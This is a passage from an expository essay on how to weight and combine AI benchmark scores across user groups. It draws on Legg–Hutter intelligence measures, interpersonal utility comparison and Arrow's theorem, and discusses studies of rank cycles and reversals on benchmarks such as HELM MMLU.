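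No program can compute $K$ exactly, so an evaluator could only approximate the measure. A larger problem for judging benefit to users is that a task's simplicity has little to do with how much people need it. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, points out that environments with a complexity of at most 100 bits almost completely determine the score, although nearly all environments are more complex. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of ordinary text. A realistic simulation of a patient asking about a medicine would need a far longer program, so group C would have almost no weight. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) similarly argues that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on this measure, because AIXI, unlike systems built for driving, doesn't start with knowledge of our particular world.

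### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the programming language, so Legg and Hutter have to pick a reference machine to define $K$. A reference machine is an idealised computer that can run any program. If a second machine can imitate the first with a translation program $c$ bits long, then an environment's complexity is at most $c$ bits greater on the second machine than on the first. They expect $c$ to be small for reasonable machines.

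They admit that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents scores higher. But they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if both machines are simple, since such agents can deal with a wide range of environments. They also report that the choice among natural machines did not much affect the ranking of the simple agents they examined.

However, a constant number of bits in $K$ becomes a constant factor in the weights, and a difference of 10 bits is a factor of 1,024. In the running example, one bit is enough to change the winner. Suppose that on one machine the programming test has a 10-bit program and the other two tests have 11-bit programs. After rescaling, programming gets half the weight and X wins. On another machine, the health test might have the 10-bit program, and then Z would win. Shortening a test's program by one bit has the same effect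 as splitting the test in two.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that weights can be chosen so that one environment almost entirely determines an agent's score. In that environment, one first action brings the maximum reward forever and another brings none. Leike and Hutter give this environment a weight of 0.999 and share the remaining 0.001 among all environments in the usual way. These weights still satisfy the formal requirements because every environment keeps some weight. An agent that starts with the good action scores above 0.999, and one that starts with the bad action scores below 0.001.

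For any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, the same technique can produce valid weights that give it almost the highest possible score. AIXI, which is ideal for one reference machine, can score close to zero on another. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

A defender of the measure can reply that nobody would choose such a strange machine, and that Legg and Hutter's argument was about simple ones. But it is hard to say which machines are natural. Hibbard (2011), in *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, shows that the measure can be unbiased only if the choice of machine is constrained. One could require that a short program be able to translate between the chosen machine and a standard one, but then someone has to choose the standard. Leike and Hutter mention an attempt to find natural machines by studying how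 easily machines can imitate each other, but it failed because the equilibrium it needed does not exist.

Short translations would not be a complete safeguard. One of Leike and Hutter's machines makes AIXI follow an arbitrary policy for as long as AIXI expects that policy to bring a reward above a threshold $\varepsilon$. With a threshold of 0.001, this machine needs at most 10 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs, although translating in the other direction may take more.

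*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contrasts this with prediction, where changing the reference machine adds at most a constant number of errors. A predictor keeps receiving data that correct its initial assumptions. An agent that wrongly expects disaster from an action may never try it, and so may never learn that it was wrong. This does not prove that two ordinary programming languages would rank today's models differently. But simplicity weights are neutral only if some reference machine is neutral, and these papers do not identify one.

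An evaluator could try to avoid weights by rejecting an agent only when another agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that this rule rejects no agent when the set includes all computable environments. For any agent and any rival, they can construct an environment that rewards the agent's choice at the point where the two behave differently. The running example has the same problem on a small scale, because each model is the best for one group.

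### Letting environments vote

Alexander's own proposal replaces weights with votes. Each environment in an infinite list votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it. To decide who wins, he uses an ultrafilter, a mathematical object that specifies which sets of environments are large enough to settle a vote. These winning sets have to follow four rules:

- The empty set does not win.
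- A winning set still wins if more environments join it.
- The environments that two winning sets have in common also form a winning set.
- If the environments are divided into two sets, one of the two wins.

Alexander is mainly interested in free ultrafilters, in which no single environment wins on its own. These exist only for infinite lists. Suppose the three user groups are the voters and neither A nor B could win alone. By the last rule, B and C together would beat A, and A and C together would beat B. C is the only group in both winning sets, so C would win alone. With any finite number of voters, the rules make one of them a dictator, which agrees with Arrow's theorem about rankings.

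With infinitely many voters, the method has several advantages. For any two agents, either one is better or they are tied. If one agent beats a second and the second beats a third, the first also beats the third, because the environments common to both winning sets favour it. Adding another agent doesn't change the order of those already there, and no single environment decides everything.

The method has serious drawbacks for anyone who wants to evaluate an actual system. Mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist and also that nobody can exhibit one, so nobody can carry out the comparison in general. The method also ignores margins, so a lead of 10,000 points counts no more than a lead of 0.00001. Alexander defends this by noting that for any environment there is another with the same rules and all rewards multiplied by 10,000. Finally, the result depends on the electorate,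 his term for the list of environments together with the ultrafilter, so one agent can beat another in one electorate and lose to it in a different one.

The rules also distribute power very unevenly. If someone divides the environments into those in English and all others, one of the two groups has no influence on any comparison. A free ultrafilter also gives no power to any finite set. The tasks people have brought to AI systems so far form a finite set, so removing all of them from the list would not change any comparison.

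### Weaker kinds of neutrality

Even without a unique set of correct weights, an evaluator can at least require that exact duplicates of a test not affect the result. Equal weights for tests fail this requirement, as the split programming test showed. Weights based on the number of users meet it, because programmers remain 50% of users however many tests represent them. Weights by request and equal weights for the three user groups also meet it. The winners under these three methods are still Y, X and Z respectively, so the requirement prevents one kind of manipulation but doesn't determine which system should win.

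Political philosophy offers a different standard, public justification, which holds that rules should rest on reasons that everyone subject to them could accept. By this standard, an evaluator should be able to justify the weights to a programmer, a student and a patient with the same reason. "Each of you counts once" is a reason all of them can understand, even if the programmer would prefer that each request count once. An evaluator who split the programming test to help X could not give the student a comparable reason. Publishing the weights and the reasons for them before anyone has seen the scores would make it harder to invent a justification for a favoured winner.

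Several sets of weights could also pass this test. An evaluator could publicly defend giving equal weight to each request or to each person, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either.

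## Putting different users' scores on one scale

An evaluator can give a programmer, a student and a patient equal weight and still favour one of them through the scale of the scores. Y wins narrowly when each person has equal weight and a point is assumed to be worth the same to everyone. If each point is worth just 8% more to a programmer than to the others, X wins.

Suppose the evaluator multiplies group $g$'s scores by $a_g$ and adds $b_g$. The weighted sum becomes

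$$\sum_g w_g\,\bigl(a_g\, s_g(m) + b_g\bigr) = \sum_g (w_g a_g)\, s_g(m) + \sum_g w_g b_g.$$

The last term is the same for every model, so adding a constant to one group's scores cannot change the ranking. Multiplying the group's scores by $a_g$, however, has the same effect as multiplying its weight by the same amount. For example, doubling the programmers' scores puts X ahead by 114.5 to 105.2. The evaluator therefore has to justify the scale as well as the weights.

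### What people's choices reveal

One way to find a scale is to observe people's choices between gambles, which give some evidence of how strongly they prefer one option to another, as well as which they prefer. Suppose the students' scores of 50 for X, 66 for Z and 78 for Y measure how useful each model is to them. A student should then be indifferent between getting Z for certain and a gamble with a 57% chance of Y and a 43% chance of X, because the gamble is also worth about 66 on average. A researcher who observes enough of these choices can work out that Z lies 57% of the way from X to Y.

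But the numbers 0, 57 and 100 fit the same choices, and so do 500, 660 and 780. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that a person's choices between gambles, if they meet a few consistency conditions, determine the person's utilities (numbers that represent preferences) only up to a positive affine transformation. This means we can multiply all of a person's utilities by a positive number and add a constant, and they will still fit all of that person's choices. The multiplier can differ from person to person, so we cannot tell from choices alone whether a student gains more from Y than a programmer gains from X.

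AI researchers face the same limit when they infer people's preferences from their behaviour. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common model, which allows for mistakes. The probability of a choice $c$ is proportional to $\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)])$, where $\mathbb{E}[U(c)]$ is the expected utility of the choice and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Doubling every utility and halving $\beta$ gives the same predictions, so a careful person with mild preferences looks just like a careless person with strong ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite the more extreme result that behaviour alone cannot rule out a person systematically acting against their own preferences.

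*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) applies this to a system that acts on behalf of several people. Each person has a reward function, which assigns a number to every action in every situation, and the system needs one policy, a rule for choosing actions. If the system adds up the reward functions and picks the best policy for the total, its choice depends on the scale of each person's rewards. Doubling one person's rewards can change the best policy for the total, even though that person's own best policy stays the same. Observers who infer rewards from behaviour therefore can't tell which scale to use.

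Their solution is to use only each person's ordering of policies. They score a policy for each person by the share of all possible policies that the person likes less. A policy that someone prefers to 80% of the alternatives gets 0.8, whatever units the rewards were in. Adding these scores across people avoids the doubling problem, but it treats a move past 10% of the possible policies as an equal gain for everyone, even though one person may care a great deal about such a move and another hardly at all.

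### Which comparisons each rule needs

Different rules for combining users' scores need different comparisons between people. Amartya Sen made this precise in 1970 by asking which changes to the scores would preserve all their meaningful information. A rule that gives a different answer after such a change depends on information the evaluator doesn't have. *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) surveys the results.

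The next table lists the main cases for rules that treat everyone alike and meet versions of Arrow's conditions. These conditions require a rule to work for every possible set of scores, rank one option above another when everyone prefers it, compare two options using only people's scores for those two, and not simply follow one person's preferences.

| What the scores tell us | Changes that lose no information | Rules that remain |
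|---|---|---|
| Each person's order (ordinal, no comparison) | A different increasing function for each person | None |
| The relative size of each person's gains (cardinal, no comparison) | A different multiplier and constant for each person | None |
| Who gains more (cardinal, comparable units) | One multiplier for all, a different constant for each person | The sum |
| Who is better off (ordinal, comparable levels) | The same increasing function for all | The score at one fixed position, such as the worst-off |
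| Who gains more and who is better off (cardinal, both) | The same multiplier and constant for all | The sum, a fixed position and some mixtures |

Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers published the result for comparable units in 1977. Without the requirement to treat people alike, their theorem allows any weighted sum of scores, so it supports adding scores but doesn't determine the weights. For comparable levels, Roberts proved that a rule must pick one person in each situation and use that person's score. A rule that treats everyone alike can pick that person only by the rank of their score, such as lowest or middle. If people with lower scores must also count at least as much as people with higher ones, the rule must use the lowest score, which is called maximin.

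The running example shows why the sum and maximin need different information. Squaring all nine scores doesn't change who is better off than whom, so maximin still picks Z, but the weighted average now puts X ahead of Y by 5,252.5 to 5,043.6. Adding 30 points to each of group C's original scores leaves all gains the same, so the average still picks Y. Maximin now picks Y too, because the lowest scores become 50 for X, 70 for Y and 64 for Z.

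Knowing the relative size of each person's gains doesn't help without comparisons between people, as Blackorby and Bossert (2004) explain in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*. A suitable multiplier and constant can turn a student's scores of 50 for X and 78 for Y into 0 and 1, 0 and 1,000, or any other two numbers in the same order. If the rule may use only those two scores to compare X with Y, the student's preference for Y is the only usable information. Model Z's score would show how large the gap is relative to other gaps, but that restriction rules it out.

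Even full comparability, the last row of the table, limits how an evaluator can weigh inequality. Roberts gives the example of two people for whom utilities of 10 and 10 are exactly as good as 8 and 14. Halving all the numbers and adding 5 loses no information, so 10 and 10 must also be as good as 9 and 12. Similarly, doubling the original numbers and subtracting 10 shows that 10 and 10 must be as good as 6 and 18. So the evaluator cannot become more averse to inequality as the gap widens, because that would require knowing when a gap is large in absolute terms.

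The mixtures in the last row, such as the average of the mean score and the lowest score, are ruled out if the evaluator also requires that people unaffected by the choice between two options have no influence on it. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) applies the same framework to AI systems that make decisions for a society. It includes this requirement, so it lists only the sum, the worst-off and the best-off for full comparability. It also considers scores with a meaningful zero, which make it possible to say that Bob is twice as satisfied as Alice. Such scores allow many more rules, including the geometric mean.

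An evaluator also needs to know more about people's gains and losses than their order by size. Suppose an evaluator knows only that one person gains more from X than either of two others loses. The two losses together could still exceed the gain. Roberts proves that if a rule can use only the order of the gains and losses between the two options being compared, it must add up the utilities of just two people and ignore everyone else. A third option can supply the missing information, even if nobody is considering choosing it. If it would give one of the losers a gain equal to the other's loss, the evaluator can add the two losses on that person's scale and compare the total with the first person's gain.

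### Whether people's gains can be compared at all

The economist Lionel Robbins held in 1932 that "there is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people", since nobody can observe another person's mind by introspection. *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List, 2002) quotes him along with an older argument by the economist William Stanley Jevons. If one person felt every pleasure and pain a thousand times as strongly as another, Jevons argued, both would make the same choices, and we could never discover the difference.

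Yet some comparisons seem obvious. Greaves and Lederman, in *Aggregating extended preferences* (2017), point out that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave, which is a comparison of levels. The difference between them was also greater than the difference an extra scoop of ice cream makes to a child, which is a comparison of units. Sen's example was Nero, whose gain from the burning of Rome was surely smaller than all the other Romans' combined losses. A sceptic has to explain why such judgments are meaningless, or what they compare if not satisfaction. But these judgments involve enormous differences, and they don't show that anyone can compare 28 points for a student with 20 points for a programmer.

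Sen showed how to use rough comparisons without treating them as exact. As Roberts describes the method, the evaluator lets the multipliers vary within a range and ranks two options only if every combination in the range gives the same order. In the running example, suppose the evaluator is confident that a point for one group is worth at most one and a half times as much as a point for another. With weights by person, X and Y then both beat Z under every permitted combination, but a difference of 7% is enough to reverse the order of X and Y. The evaluator can therefore defensibly report that X and Y are both better than Z and that the order of X and Y is unsettled.

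The economist John Harsanyi, also known for a theorem in favour of adding utilities, proposed basing more exact comparisons on extended preferences. An ordinary preference is between outcomes for oneself, while an extended preference is between whole lives, including the personal characteristics of whoever lives them. For example, someone might prefer being a student with that student's tastes and using model Y to being a programmer with that programmer's tastes and using model X. If everyone had the same extended preferences, these would provide a common scale.

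According to an influential argument, everyone must rank fully described lives the same way. People's preferences differ because of things such as their upbringing or biology. If we include all these causes in the description of each life, nothing is left to make two people rank the lives differently. Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, objects that this argument confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. A programmer who considers the life of a student raised in poverty is ranking an option that includes poverty, but poverty has not shaped the programmer's own preferences. Two people can therefore consider the same fully described lives and rank them differently.

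If extended preferences differ, someone has to combine them, and Greaves and Lederman show that combining them leads to a problem related to Arrow's theorem. They recommend developing rules that give up the independence condition, so that the comparison of two lives can also depend on how people rank other lives. People might also prefer a life for reasons other than how well it goes. Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, mentions someone who would choose a life because it is noble. If people instead prefer a life because they think it is better for the person living it, they have already made the comparison that their preference was supposed to support.

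List accepts Jevons's point that the evidence doesn't determine how people's utilities compare, but denies that comparisons are therefore impossible. He draws a parallel with the philosopher W. V. Quine's account of translation. In Quine's example, a linguist hears a speaker say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and according to Quine no observation of the speaker's behaviour could decide between them. People translate successfully anyway, because they follow conventions and prefer simple interpretations.

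List suggests two ways to compare utility between people. One is to assume that observable signs of satisfaction, such as facial expressions or what people say about their feelings, mean the same for everyone unless there is evidence to the contrary. The other is to choose two situations, such as severe deprivation and having all one needs, and stipulate that each is equally good for everyone. Combined with people's choices between gambles, these two fixed points make both gains and levels of utility comparable. Even one shared dividing line, such as the one between being helped and being harmed, is enough for some rule to satisfy all of Arrow's conditions.

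For AI systems, the two fixed points on the scale could be having no assistant and having an expert do the task perfectly. This assumes, without proving, that losing the assistant is equally bad for a programmer and a patient. A patient with no access to a doctor could reasonably object, but because the assumption is stated openly, the patient can argue for a different one. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Good*, Coakley similarly sees such comparisons as difficult because our knowledge is limited, not as impossible.

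Benefits to users could also be measured in money. Roberts describes a money-metric utility, which is the income that would make a person exactly as well off in some standard situation as they are now. An evaluator could similarly ask how much extra income would be as good for a user as switching from one model to another. The answers would all be in the same currency, but treating equal amounts as equal benefits assumes that a hundred dollars is worth the same to a student as to a well-paid programmer. Most people would expect it to be worth more to the student.

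### The zero-one rule

The zero-one rule gives each person's worst option a utility of 0 and their best option 1, with the others in between. It is usually defended on the grounds that giving everyone the same range is fair, but Hausman argues for it from the theory that a person's welfare consists in the satisfaction of their preferences. On this theory, a preference is satisfied if the world is as the person wants it to be, whatever they feel about it. If two people are at the bottom of their rankings, neither has any preferences satisfied, so neither can be worse off than the other. The same reasoning applies at the top. Anyone who says that one person's bottom is lower must have something besides preference satisfaction in mind, such as the intensity of suffering.

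Hausman thinks the rule gives implausible answers, since it ranks people who can imagine greater bliss as worse off than others in the same circumstances. He does not recommend it as a guide to policy, and he takes its implausible answers as a reason to reject the theory that welfare is preference satisfaction. Weintraub, in a reply also called *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, thinks his arguments for the rule fail. She adds that if a theory of welfare has to permit ethically acceptable comparisons, other plausible theories may fail too.

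An evaluator can apply a version of the rule to the running example by rescaling each group's scores so that the group's lowest-scoring model gets 0 and its highest-scoring model gets 1. For the programmers, Z scores 64, Y scores 70 and X scores 90, so Y's new score is (70 − 64)/(90 − 64) = 0.231.

| User group | Weight | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: programmers | 50% | 1 | 0.231 | 0 |
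| B: students | 40% | 0 | 1 | 0.571 |
| C: health questions | 10% | 0.227 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted average | | 0.523 | 0.515 | 0.329 |

The winner changes from Y to X. Suppose the evaluator then adds a model W that scores 20 with programmers, 50 with students and 40 on health questions. It does no better than X or Y in any group, so nobody has a reason to choose it. But W is now the programmers' worst model, and the range of their scores grows from 26 points to 70. Model Y's score with programmers rises from 0.231 to 0.714, and its average rises to 0.757. Model X's average stays at 0.523, so Y wins again.

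Adding W changed how much each group counts. Stretching a group's scores divides them by their range, so each group's effective weight is its original weight divided by its range, rescaled so that the weights sum to 1. Before the evaluator added W, these weights were 50.5% for programmers, 37.5% for students and 11.9% for people with health questions. Afterwards they are 27.5%, 55% and 17.5%. A developer could therefore make Y win by entering a model that is terrible at programming.

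Hausman's own version doesn't have this problem. His range covers everything a person has ever conceived of, not just the options on offer, so adding a model doesn't change it. But the evaluator would need to know the best and worst outcomes each user can imagine, which no test of AI systems measures. Stretching the scores of the available models also gives a group that is almost indifferent the same influence per person as one for which the choice is very important. If group C's scores were 60, 60.5 and 61, the rule would treat that one-point difference as mattering as much to each patient as a 26-point difference matters to each programmer.

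*Policy Aggregation* also rescales each person's results to run from 0 to 1, but it sets the endpoints using all possible policies in an environment, which is closer to Hausman's version. Adding an option that was already possible cannot change the endpoints, although a change in what the system can do might.

### Tests with different units

Evaluators meet the same problem when they combine tests. The result may be a percentage of correct answers on one test, the time taken on another, and an Elo rating on a third. Elo ratings, which come from chess, are rescaled Bradley–Terry scores. On the usual scale, a system with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of comparisons. Every way of making these results comparable assumes that a given gain on one test is worth a certain gain on another.

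The table compares four methods using the running example's weights by person. The last column shows the effect of adding a model that is no better than X or Y in any group.

| Method | Gains it treats as equal | Winner among X, Y and Z | Can a weak extra model reverse X and Y? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed range | Equal shares of a range set in advance | Y, with a range of 0 to 100 | No |
| Observed range | Equal shares of the gap between the best and worst model | X | Yes |
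| Standardising by spread | Equal numbers of standard deviations | Y | Yes |
| Geometric mean | Equal percentage changes | Y | No |

Artificial Analysis converts Elo ratings on AA-Briefcase, a test of long business projects, to a fixed scale from 0 to 1. It subtracts 500 from a model's rating, divides by 2,000, and sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. The company assigns one reference model a rating of 1,000, which becomes 0.25. Within the scale's limits, each extra 100 Elo points add 0.05 to the test score. Because the test has 15% of the weight in the company's index, which runs from 0 to 100, they also add 0.75 points to the index.

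On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test with 10% of the weight, a model would have to pass about five more of the 66 tasks to gain the same 0.75 points. If the company divided by 1,000 instead of 2,000, 100 Elo points would be worth about ten tasks, although the published weights would be the same. The choice of 2,000 therefore affects the index as much as the choice of 15%. A fixed range at least keeps the value of an Elo point, measured in tasks, constant when new models arrive. The company also freezes a model's rating when it adds the model to the index. It says it may update the range as models improve, which would change how many tasks an Elo point is worth.

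Standardising by spread means subtracting the average score on a test and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how far apart the models' scores are. It is useful when nobody knows the natural limits of a scale. In the running example, Y leads X by 0.16 to 0.14, but adding a model with scores of 64, 20 and 40 puts X ahead, because the students' scores become much more spread out and each point on their test counts for less. The method also inflates small differences. If all the models have nearly the same accuracy, the standard deviation is small, so a difference due to chance can count as much as a large improvement on another test.

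Philip Fleming and John Wallace argued for the geometric mean in *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (1986), a paper about computer speed. Engineers often divided each computer's results by those of a reference computer and averaged the ratios. Fleming and Wallace showed that the winner could depend on the choice of reference. In the running example, Y's weighted average ratio is 1.10 when X is the reference, so Y seems 10% better. But when Y is the reference, X's weighted average ratio is 1.01, so X seems 1% better.

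The geometric mean multiplies the scores instead of adding them, and uses the weights as exponents:

$$G(m) = \prod_g s_g(m)^{w_g}.$$

For X, this is $90^{0.5} \times 50^{0.4} \times 45^{0.1} = 66.4$. Model Y gets 69.1 and Z gets 64.6. Dividing a group's scores by a reference model's score changes all the results by the same factor, so Y is 4% ahead of X whichever model is the reference. Doubling the programmers' scores doesn't change that lead either, since it multiplies every model's result by the square root of 2.

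The geometric mean is also useful for times. Suppose X needs 10 minutes for one task and 30 for another, while Y needs 18 for each. Y has the lower average time, 18 minutes against 20. But if we convert the times to speeds, X averages 4 tasks an hour and Y only 3.3. The geometric mean favours X both ways, because converting times to speeds inverts every ratio.

In Sen's terms, the geometric mean needs no common unit, since each group's scores can be multiplied by a different number. According to List's table of informational conditions, rules satisfying Arrow's conditions exist in this case, even though neither gains nor levels are comparable. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) argues more generally that welfare comparisons are unnecessary for social choice in a narrow sense but necessary in a broader sense. The geometric mean fits this description because it avoids comparing points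 but still treats a 10% improvement for a programmer as equal to a 10% improvement for a patient. It also requires a meaningful zero for each group.

Where a test's zero is set can determine which model wins. Suppose the programming test is multiple choice and a model could get 25 points by guessing. An evaluator might reasonably subtract those 25 points from every model's programming score. This would not change the order in a weighted average, but the geometric mean would now put X ahead of Y by 56.4 to 55.4. With the geometric mean, a zero on any test would also make a model's overall score zero, however well it did on the others.

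The size of an improvement also depends on whether a test counts successes or failures. Raising accuracy from 98% to 99% increases the number of correct answers by about 1% but halves the number of errors. The 1% may be the better measure for someone drafting text who checks every line, while a patient who cannot check the answers might care much more about the halved risk of a wrong one.

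## Combining rankings, and what Arrow's theorem rules out

Rankings seem to avoid the problem of scales. An evaluator can tell which model came first, second and last on a test whether the test reports percentages, minutes or Elo ratings, and changing the units doesn't change that order. In the running example, the three groups rank the models like this:

| User group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
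| A: programmers | X | Y | Z |
| B: students | Y | Z | X |
| C: health questions | Z | X | Y |

Suppose each group gets one vote on each pair of models. Programmers and group C prefer X to Y, so X beats Y by two votes to one. Programmers and students prefer Y to Z, and students and group C prefer Z to X. No model is best, because each loses to another by a majority vote. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785.

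A cycle lets whoever arranges the comparisons choose the winner. If the evaluator compares X with Y first and then compares the winner with Z, Z wins. Starting with Y and Z makes X the winner, and starting with X and Z makes Y the winner.

Weighting the votes by number of users doesn't solve the problem. X beats Y by 60% to 40% and Y beats Z by 90% to 10%, so X should rank above Z, but X and Z tie at 50%. If programmers were 49% of users and students 41%, Z would beat X, forming a cycle. If programmers were 51%, they would win every vote, and the overall ranking would be the same as theirs.

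### Arrow's conditions

Majority voting is only one rule, and another might do better. Kenneth Arrow, then still a graduate student, proved that with three or more options no rule based only on rankings can meet five conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives them in their modern form. With models as the options and user groups as the voters, they are:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule gives a result for every possible combination of group rankings.
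- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Pareto condition:** if every group ranks X above Y, X ranks above Y overall.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the overall order of X and Y depends only on how each group orders those two. It can't change because students move Z up or down.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no group is a dictator, meaning a group whose preference for one model over another always prevails, whatever the others prefer.

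Majority voting meets all of these except social ordering. Three groups can rank three models in 2,197 combinations, counting ties, and any rule that meets the other four conditions must fail to produce a social ordering for at least one of them.

### Why the conditions conflict

D'Antoni (2024), in *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, shows that for every non-dictatorial rule, some rankings lead to a contradiction like Condorcet's. The proof below, for three groups, is different but also uses the rankings in the table.

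Under any rule that meets the first four conditions, a set of groups *decides* X over Y if the rule puts X above Y whenever every group in the set prefers X and every other group prefers Y. If the rule puts X above Y in one such case, it does so in all of them, because independence means that how the groups rank Z can't affect the order of X and Y.

**Step 1: deciding one pair means deciding every pair.** Suppose the result puts X above Y whenever programmers do, whatever the other two groups prefer. Now suppose programmers rank X first, Y second and Z third, while the other groups put Y above both X and Z. The result puts X above Y because programmers decide that pair, and Y above Z because everyone prefers Y. Since the result is a ranking, it must also put X above Z. The other groups could have ordered X and Z either way, so by independence programmers get X above Z whatever the others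 prefer. Repeating this argument with the models in different roles covers every pair, which makes programmers a dictator. The same reasoning shows that if two groups together decide one pair, they decide every pair.

**Step 2: either group C is a dictator, or the other two groups decide every pair.** Suppose programmers and students both rank three models in the order X, Y, Z, and group C ranks them Y, Z, X. Everyone puts Y above Z, so Y comes above Z overall. If X also comes above Z, programmers and students have won that pair against group C, and by step 1 they decide every pair. If X doesn't come above Z, it comes below Y, because Y is above Z. Group C has then won the pair X and Y against both other groups, and by step 1 it is a dictator.

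**Step 3: if programmers and students decide every pair, one of them is a dictator.** In the table, programmers and students both put Y above Z, so Y comes above Z overall. If X also comes above Z, programmers have won that pair against both other groups. If it doesn't, Y comes above X, and students have won that pair against both other groups. By step 1, whichever group won is a dictator.

With more than three groups, the same splitting continues until one group is left.

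### Cycles and rank flips on a real benchmark

Arrow's theorem shows that failures are possible, but not how often they occur. Gordienko and colleagues looked for them in HELM MMLU, which records the results of 23 language models on questions in 57 subjects. HELM measures accuracy, the time a model takes and the length of its output, and the study treats each measurement as a voter. These are three models' results in formal logic:

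| Metric | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.40) |
| Time in seconds | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (0.49) |
| Length in bytes | GPT-3.5 (1.00) | GPT-4 (1.17) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. This is the same cycle as in the running example, with metrics in place of user groups. Gordienko and colleagues searched sets of three metrics and found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

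That number makes cycles seem more common than they are, because a subject counts if the search finds even one cycle. The study also examined 198,702 combinations of a subject, a set of models and a set of metrics. Majority voting produced a proper ranking in 93.65% of them, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. It always did so with three accuracy metrics, but only in 80.84% of cases with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, such as time and length.

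An evaluator can avoid cycles by averaging each model's ranks across the metrics, but then adding a new model can reverse the order of two others. In high school world history, Claude-3-Opus ranked third among 15 models, ahead of Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Adding Llama-2 dropped Claude-3-Opus to fifth, behind both. Llama-2 was the least accurate model, so it didn't change the others' ranks on accuracy. But it was faster than Claude-3-Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered only Claude-3-Opus's rank on time, by one place. The researchers found similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

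Few people would choose among these old models today, but the failures come from the rules and would occur with any models that had the same rankings.

### Diverse benchmarks are less stable

Gordienko and colleagues build on the work of Zhang and Hardt, who applied Arrow's theorem to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters. Zhang and Hardt's version of independence covers changes to the list of models, so adding a model must not reverse the order of two already there. They then measured how strongly existing benchmarks violate this condition and how the violations relate to disagreement between tasks.

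They call this disagreement diversity and define it as

$$W = 1 - \frac{12\,\Sigma}{n^2(m^3 - m)}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks and $m$ is the number of models. Each model's total is the sum of its ranks over all tasks, and $\Sigma$ is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. If all tasks rank the models in the same order, $W$ is 0. In the running example, each model comes first, second and third once, so the totals are equal, $\Sigma$ is 0 and $W$ is 1, the maximum.

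Zhang and Hardt took the top 20% of models on each of the 11 benchmarks that use only ranks and searched for the lower-ranked models whose addition would most change the order of the top ones. On more than half of the benchmarks, adding lower-ranked models could move some top model by at least half the length of the list.

Adding a model to a benchmark that takes a plain average of scores can't reorder two others, so researchers tested seven such benchmarks by replacing some of the correct answers in each task with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models without changing their expected order on the task, and it has the same effect as lowering the task's weight. On SuperGLUE, a language benchmark with a diversity of 0.13, the worst such change they found reversed the order of 12% of all pairs of models. On the more varied OpenLLM, with a diversity of 0.82, the worst one found reversed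 54%.

The correlation between diversity and the share of reversed pairs was 0.96 across the benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 across those that use ranks, where missing results made diversity harder to measure.

Some of this trade-off is unavoidable. If all tasks rank the models in the same order, no set of weights can reverse any two models, and the more the tasks disagree, the more the weights matter. The numbers are also worst cases, found by a search that could keep as little as 1% of a task's answers, which amounts to cutting the task's weight a hundredfold. When the search had to keep at least half the answers, the share of reversed pairs on OpenLLM fell to 13%, which is still a lot for a leaderboard whose readers mostly look at the top few places.

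### Ruling out some rankings

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most social choice theorists now use Arrow's theorem to study which of its conditions are worth giving up. One candidate is unrestricted domain, because some combinations of rankings may never occur.

The best-known restriction is single-peakedness, which means that the models can be arranged along a line, for example from smallest to largest, so that every voter has one favourite and likes models less the further they are from it in either direction. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting then always gives a ranking if the number of voters is odd. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, who is in the middle when voters are ordered by their favourites.

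Rankings of three models are single-peaked only if the models can be placed on a line so that no group ranks the middle one last. In the running example, each model is ranked last by some group, so no order meets this condition. If Y scored 46 with group C instead of 40, X would replace Y as that group's worst model. The rankings would then be single-peaked along the line X, Y, Z, and majority voting would rank Y first, Z second and X third.

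Gordienko and colleagues checked 3,486 settings, each combining one of 83 sets of models with one of 42 sets of metrics. In 1,426 of these settings (41%), rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. This was true of 411 of the 415 settings where all the metrics measured accuracy (99%), but only 1,015 of the 3,071 with at least one efficiency metric (33%). So rankings are most reliably single-peaked when the metrics measure nearly the same thing, which is also when an overall ranking is least controversial.

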